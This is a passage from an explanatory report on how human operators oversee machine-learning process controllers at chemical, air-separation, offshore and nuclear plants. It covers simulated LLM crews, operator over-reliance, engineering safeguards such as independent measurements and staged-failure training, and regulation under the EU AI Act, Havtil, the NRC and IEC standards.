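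In May the same group published *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of whole crews. Three agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the crews at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Each agent had a rank, duties and typical behaviour under stress. A program fed them the historical plant events round by round, and another agent scored the conversation afterwards.

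Ten of the 23 usable simulation runs for Three Mile Island and 10 of the 19 for Chernobyl met all the criteria for matching the historical record. In the Three Mile Island runs that met the criteria, the simulated crew took 135 minutes on average to reach the right diagnosis, while the real crew took 138.

That agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears, because a hidden moderator steered the agents. When an agent reached the correct diagnosis too early, or a junior agent challenged a senior one too firmly, the moderator sent it a private correction for the next round. In pilot runs without the moderator, agents found the right answer substantially sooner than the real crew did. The simulated crew also reportedly suppressed every dissenting view in every run, which is to be expected if the moderator corrects dissent. DeepSeek's training data very probably also included accounts of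 both accidents.

Even with the steering, the share of procedural decisions that the scoring agent judged wrong ranged from 0% to 100% across runs of the same accident, and every mismatch with the record came from this measure. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rather than the simulated behaviour. Whatever the cause, an analyst could not take an error probability from this measure.

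A fairer test would include a crew that succeeded. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as one did at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The Davis-Besse operators recognised the problem and isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. If agents without a moderator were slow in the Three Mile Island case and quick in the Davis-Besse case, the simulation would help explain how crews perform. Estimating how often such failures happen would still require simulating many ordinary crews, most of whom never appear in accident reports.

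For now, simulated operators are useful for finding screens that take too long to navigate and for choosing which scenarios to try with real crews. They cannot replace measurements of how often operators miss a machine learning system's errors, because none of these three models has passed a test against such measurements.

### When software judges the operator

Software that estimates the operator's state is another learned system that can be wrong without any visible sign. In Akash and colleagues' model, a response within about 1.2 seconds suggests low workload. At the reactor, a quick approval might come from an operator who understands the situation or from one who has stopped reading the recommendations. If the software removes details from the screen after quick approvals, or fails to add them, it gives the operator who has stopped reading even less reason to check.

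The software also needs an accurate estimate of how reliable the advice is. Akash and colleagues knew that their robot was right 70% of the time because they had programmed it that way. When the more reactive feed arrives at the reactor, the controller's reliability drops without anyone knowing. Software that judges trust by the controller's past record would classify the operator's high trust as justified when it had become dangerous. The same unfamiliar feed would have caused both the controller's error and the misjudgement of the operator's trust, so the software could not serve as an independent check on the controller.

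False alarms are another problem. Suppose the software recognises 90% of inattentive periods and wrongly flags 10% of attentive ones. If the operator is inattentive 5% of the time, only about a third of the software's prompts are justified. Operators may start to dismiss the prompts, or click through trend plots to look attentive, which would corrupt the data the software learns from.

The harm from a wrong estimate depends on what the software is allowed to change. If it can only add a prompt, a wrong estimate usually delays the operator by a few seconds, although even that delay matters during an upset. If it can also hide measurements to reduce workload, a wrong estimate may lead it to hide the temperature of the water leaving the jacket, which would have revealed the controller's error.

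## Measures that reduce the risk and the rules that require them

Software that assesses the operator can reduce these risks, but so can simpler measures, which vary in how much they depend on the operator. For example, a separate shutdown valve works even if the operator is busy elsewhere, whereas operators must remember their training months later for it to work. The table starts with the measures that depend least on the operator.

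| Measure | What the operator has to do | Main support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the controller and a separate shutdown system | Nothing | Failure data on equipment |
| Independent measurements on the display | Look at them and believe them | Accidents and expert opinion |
| A judgement before the advice appears | Decide before and after seeing it | Experiments outside process plants |
| Warnings about unfamiliar inputs | Respond to the warning | Tests of software, not of operators |
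| Training with staged failures | Apply the lesson later | Small laboratory experiments |
| Regular manual operation | Run the process by hand | Experiments with flight simulators |
| Records of overrides and missed errors | Accept being tested | Expert opinion |

### Limits that work without the operator

Engineers can restrict which valves a learned controller may move, and how far and how fast. They can also add a conventional rule that takes over when a measurement passes a limit. At the example reactor, such a rule could open the cooling valve fully when a separate sensor reads 90 °C. If the temperature were rising one degree a minute, the rule would act five minutes before the alarm. Extra cooling takes five minutes to work, so the temperature would stop rising at about 95 °C without any action by the operator.

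If this rule fails 1 time in 10, independently of the other safeguards, it might reduce the frequency of vessel bursts from once in 380 years to once in 3,800, assuming high dependence between controller and operator. The shutdown system also needs its own cooling valve, because sharing one raised the system's failure probability from 1% to about 3.5% in the earlier example.

Engineers can base these estimates on decades of failure records for valves and sensors, without guessing how much the operator trusts the controller. The costs are extra equipment and lost production when the rule acts unnecessarily. Too much cooling can also let unreacted liquid build up, so the rule should reduce the feed at the same time. If the rule corrects the controller's errors without alerting the operator, the operator may never learn that the controller makes them, so the control system should display and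 count every intervention.

### Measurements that bypass the controller

An accident at an air separation plant in Nanjing shows the uses and limits of independent measurements. The plant supplies oxygen to a steelworks. An operator needs 80 to 100 manual actions to change the oxygen output by 5% within 20 minutes, so the plant automated the task with model predictive control, a common kind of advanced process control. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes how an engineer's calibration left an argon measurement about 2.6% too low. The controller relied heavily on that measurement and began to make wrong adjustments.

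The operators did not understand these moves and left the controller on until an alarm sounded. The alarm used a different argon measurement, so the calibration error did not affect it. The operators then ran the plant by hand, but slowly and inefficiently, and it passed the limit at which production has to stop immediately. The upset lasted six hours, wasted a large amount of argon and disrupted steel production.

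A display that compared the two measurements might have exposed the error before the alarm. At the example reactor, the equivalent display would show the reading from a second thermometer and the temperature of the water leaving the jacket. If such a display reduced the dependence between operator and controller from high to low, the operator would miss about 10% of the controller's errors instead of 53%, and the vessel might burst once in 2,000 years instead of once in 380. Nobody has measured whether a display has that much effect. In the AutoCAMS experiments, some participants looked at the readings that contradicted the aid and still accepted its diagnosis.

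Extra instruments need maintenance, and their readings can differ. If one thermometer reads 80 °C and another 88 °C, the operator knows one is wrong but not which. Comparing them with a third thermometer would usually identify the faulty one.

### Judging before seeing the advice

If the reactor software only gave advice, engineers could require operators to enter their own choice of cooling flow before the software showed its recommendation. The recommendation then could not influence the operators' first judgement.

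Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In an online experiment, 199 people chose ingredients for healthier meals with help from a simulated AI. Designs that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues conclude that forcing people to think first seems to only partly counter the influence of a system's output.

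People who make their own judgement before seeing automated advice can still abandon a correct one. In the controlled studies that Stein reviews, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. The endoscopists in Campagner and colleagues' analysis also gave their own diagnosis first, and their errors became more dependent on the AI's errors after they saw its answer.

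For AI-assisted nuclear safety reviews, Stein recommends that a qualified person form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output. He would require this only for findings with serious consequences, because it takes time. This step is also unsuitable for a controller that moves a valve every few seconds, or for an upset in which the operator has ten minutes to respond. But in routine work, it would give the plant a record of what operators would have done alone, which engineers need to find out whether the operator and the AI do better together than either would separately.

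### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

A learned system can warn the operator when its inputs differ from its training data. Checking each measurement against its usual range is not enough, because two normal values can form an abnormal combination. A common remedy is to calculate a distance that takes into account how measurements vary together. For two measurements it is

d² = (x² + y² − 2ρxy) / (1 − ρ²)

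Here x and y are the measurements' departures from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them.

At the reactor, x is the feed rate, y is the heat carried away by the cooling water, and the correlation between them is 0.9. When both are two standard deviations high, d² is 4.2, which is unremarkable because more feed normally gives off more heat. When the new feed arrives, the feed rate is average but the heat is two standard deviations high, so d² is 21. If both measurements follow bell curves, a value that high would occur by chance only about once in 36,000 readings.

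The warning works only if the software has the right measurements. The three measurements that the reactor's controller reads all look normal when the new feed arrives, so engineers would also have to give the warning software the temperature of the water leaving the jacket. Telling the control room when the supplier changes would cost even less.

The evidence that such warnings help people is weak. According to Sterz and colleagues, studies have found inconsistent benefits from showing confidence scores. They describe a more promising design called conformal prediction, in which the software offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains only one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people chose more accurately from the set than from all possible answers. But the chosen probability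 holds only if new cases resemble those used to calibrate the software, so it can fail when the feed changes.

Warnings can also be false. If they become frequent, operators will learn to ignore them, as they did with the fault detector.

### Training with staged failures

Operators can learn in a simulator that a controller sometimes fails, before it fails in the plant. The best evidence for this comes from the AutoCAMS experiments, and it is mixed. After experiencing alarms that failed to sound, participants monitored the alarms better but still accepted wrong diagnoses. In a related experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses during training (*Misuse of automated decision aids*, 2008). Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate complacency. Training therefore seems to work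 best against the kinds of failure it includes.

After the accident in Nanjing, Yang and colleagues built a training program with a "troublemaker" mode. In this mode, the controller runs a simulated plant in one of ten ways chosen at random, nine of them faulty. It may use the wrong targets, move valves at mismatched rates or act on a false measurement. The trainee watches and decides whether to keep trusting the controller or take over. In other modes, trainees can watch the controller work, share control of the valves with it or get advice from it. Yang and colleagues report that the program helped novices learn faster and made operation safer.

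However, because the troublemaker fails so often, trainees could learn to take over too readily. If the ten modes are equally likely, a trainee who always takes over will be right nine times out of ten, but the same habit would be harmful in a plant where the controller is nearly always right. Trainers could add many more normal runs, but this would make each session longer. None of these studies shows how long the benefit lasts, and operators may need to repeat the training after every significant update to the controller.

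### Regular manual operation

Running the process by hand preserves skill and may make operators more alert. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a flight simulation in which software monitored the engine gauges. During the first 40 minutes, participants noticed few of the faults that the software missed. Some then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes. When the software resumed monitoring, they noticed significantly more of the faults it missed than before. The experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it cannot show whether a manual shift once a month would have a similar effect.

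The main evidence on preserving skill is the study of 16 airline pilots, in which lack of practice had harmed the pilots' judgement more than their handling of the controls. Stein recommends that safety reviewers regularly do exercises without AI, and Mussi and colleagues argue that AI in power grids, railways and air traffic must preserve human skills, though both are expert opinions.

Practising manual control may use little extra energy. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller uses 40% less steam than manual control. If five operators each ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, the plant would still save about 38%.

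The effect on safety can be larger. At the example reactor, an operator working alone misses 1 problem in 20, whereas the controller makes an error once in 100 deliveries. The same practice schedule would add about one emergency stop every seven years to the current rate of one every four years. It would prevent as many stops as it adds only if it cut the share of controller errors that operators miss from 53% to about 26%. Plants can avoid most of this risk by using a simulator, having a second operator watch, or scheduling practice between feed deliveries. But an operator who never handles a change of feed by hand does not practice the hardest part of the job.

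### Records of overrides and missed errors

Managers could record how often operators accept, change or reject a system's recommendations. Stein suggests that a falling rate of changes may be an early sign of over-reliance. It may also mean that the software has improved, so he recommends blind tests as well, in which supervisors insert known errors and record how often operators notice them.

If each of the reactor's five operators takes one such test a month on a simulator, there will be 15 tests a quarter. Operators who miss 10% of errors would miss five or more in a quarter only about 1% of the time. If they miss 40%, this would happen 78% of the time. Managers could notice a serious decline within months, whereas a change in the number of emergency stops would take years to become clear. Operators who expect a test may be more alert than usual, so the miss rate in normal operation could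 be higher.

Records can also discourage good decisions. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may accept outputs they believe are wrong. Yet in experiments that Stein reviewed, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, while merely having to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect. Managers could reduce the problem by reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations as carefully as the rejected ones.

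### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply or use AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as the circumstances warrant, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
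- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues call the items in Article 14 a loose collection. Some are precise, such as a stop button, and others are vague, such as understanding a system's limits. They also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. That gap matters at the example reactor, where the operator does not know that the feed has changed. A stop button is not enough there either, because the reaction keeps giving off heat after the operator switches off the controller, so both the process and the software need a safe state.

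The act treats safety components as high-risk only in certain infrastructure and products, so many industrial systems do not count as high-risk. A safety component is roughly a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes, with some exceptions for minor tasks | 2 December 2027 |
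| Safety component of a regulated product, such as some machinery, that needs an outside safety assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Learned controller for a chemical reactor, sold as ordinary process software | Probably not | None |
| Software that only advises on saving steam or plans routine maintenance | Usually not | None |

It is uncertain whether the EU AI Act classes AI used in oil and gas production as high-risk. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Norway's offshore safety regulator, expect AI in the offshore industry to count as high-risk because energy production is critical infrastructure. However, the act's list mentions the supply of gas and electricity but not oil production.

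The dates come from an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the first group would have started. The National Law Review confirms that the new date of December 2027 covers critical infrastructure, and the business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the new timetable as fixed. Systems already on the market may be exempt from the duties for longer, because the act covers them only if their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment also clarified this exemption's scope.

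As of October 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any plant, and it may never cover a controller like the one at the example reactor.

### Norway's offshore regulator

Norway applies its existing offshore safety rules to AI. In May 2025 the regulator, Havtil, sent companies a memorandum explaining how. According to Havtil's *Follow up of artificial intelligence and safety*, fire detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems that are required to be independent must remain so when they include AI. Displays must show the limits and uncertainties of AI results in a form users can easily understand. Companies must test AI under failure and accident conditions as well as in normal operation, provide enough competent staff to monitor it, and include its users in training and drills.

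These requirements already apply and cover several of the measures above. Companies decide how to meet them, so a company could satisfy the rule on displays with either a confidence figure or an independent measurement, although the two do not offer the same protection.

Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* also reports that companies were managing the risks poorly. Many relied on a person to monitor the AI and intervene if it failed, without using research on how well people do this. Drawing on audits and meetings since 2018, Lootz and colleagues report that some developers knew little about major accidents and some suppliers did not tell buyers when they updated the software. They also report that risk assessments usually considered one person with one system, although a control room contains several people and systems.

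These observations come from the regulator's staff, who do not report how many companies had each problem. They also met developers who understood the risks well. Nobody had reported an AI incident to Havtil, but the industry had no criteria for reporting one, so the lack of reports is not good evidence of safety.

Enforcement can take years. In June 2022, Havtil ordered Equinor to set criteria for testing and using Novos, an automated drilling control system. By September 2025, Equinor had introduced the system on more facilities, although it still rated it only as "ready for first use". Havtil's *Order to Equinor technology development and use of digital well planning* calls this a serious breach of the regulations and requires Equinor to demonstrate that the system meets the rules before installing it anywhere else, with a deadline of June 2026.

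In February 2026, the regulator Havtil gave a second company a similar order, described in *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations*. Havtil does not describe either company's system as using machine learning, but the same rule on testing new technology applies to systems that do.

### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators generally start from their existing rules too. At existing US power reactors, only licensed operators may work the controls, and nobody may use other equipment that affects the reaction without a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. A learned system could therefore advise the operators without changing who is in charge, but one that moved control rods by itself would be much harder to fit into these rules.

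The most relevant guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) predates the current interest in AI. As Stein explains, NUREG-0711, the NRC's programme for reviewing human factors, requires companies to justify which tasks they automate and to show that operators can take over if the automation fails. This is stricter than a general duty to keep a person involved. The NRC's AI plan for 2023 to 2027 distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from software that assists human decisions to software that decides without human intervention.

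In joint principles published in 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators advise AI developers to build on existing safety engineering and to consider people and organisations as well as software. In guidance published in 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends stricter treatment for riskier uses of AI.

Stein sees a gap in all this guidance. A company may show at the start that its operators can detect the system's errors, but the operators may become worse at it after two years of good results. He recommends monitoring people's behaviour for as long as the system is in use. New plant designs may make such monitoring more important. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, write that automation and passive safety systems are changing what it means to operate a reactor, including how people stay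 aware of its condition and when they intervene.

### Standards for alarms and safety systems

Process plants also follow technical standards, which regulators and insurers often treat as good practice. IEC 61511, the standard for safety shutdown systems in the process industries, sets limits on ordinary control equipment that also apply to a learned controller, although the standard was not written for machine learning. An analyst may credit such equipment with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten, and may not assume that its dangerous failures are rarer than one in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). The analyst therefore cannot use a supplier's claim of one error in a million hours to exceed these limits unless the controller meets the much stricter requirements for safety systems.

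Those requirements allow little use of learned software. IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, advises against using artificial intelligence (AI) to correct faults in any safety function that must work in more than 99 of 100 demands. This advice dates from 2010 and does not cover every use of machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements, sorts AI into three classes: systems that engineers can develop under existing safety standards, systems that need additional measures, and systems for which no adequate measures are known.

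The standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 define an alarm as a signal that calls for a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, the plant has to document the cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the right response and the time available. If a learned detector reports only that something is abnormal, its output does not meet this definition. Engineers can show that output separately as an alert, so that it does not distract the operator from alarms. The operator may then notice it later, and an analyst should not count it as a layer of protection.

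### Is human oversight a workable safeguard?

Nearly all these rules rely on a person to catch the system's errors, and critics say people do this badly. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence that people can perform the oversight required of them. He argued that such rules can make a flawed system look acceptable because someone is nominally in charge. He would require organisations to show that oversight works before relying on it. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that companies often introduce AI because they expect it to outperform people, then ask the same people to find its mistakes.

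Supporters of human oversight can point to cases where people caught errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child-welfare office where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. But the workers had other information about each family, so the study supports oversight only by people who have evidence independent of the system's output.

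Sterz and colleagues propose that oversight is effective only if the person overseeing the system meets four conditions. The operator of the example reactor could fail to meet any of them.

The person must have causal power, the ability to change the outcome. If the cooling valve is already fully open, taking control of it achieves nothing. They need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation and what to do. The operator lacks this if nobody has announced the new feed. They also need self-control, including the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues write that oversight fails if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Watching for an error that occurs about once in two years is very likely such a job. Finally, they need fitting intentions. An operator who expects criticism for lost production may hesitate to stop the feed.

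These conditions help a company see why a person might fail and which measure could help. For example, announcing a new feed improves knowledge but not attention. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much attention or knowledge is enough because that depends on the situation.

Judging by the reactor's event tree, both sides are partly right. Even with high dependence, the operator corrects nearly half of the controller's errors, so supervision is worth having. But a company that assumed the usual success rate for an alarm response, nine errors corrected in ten, would overestimate the reactor's safety and might decide that it did not need a separate cooling valve.

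Rules could prevent this mistake by requiring companies to measure how often operators catch errors. The NRC comes close to this by requiring proof that operators can take over. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to make oversight possible, but it does not require anyone to test how well operators carry it out.
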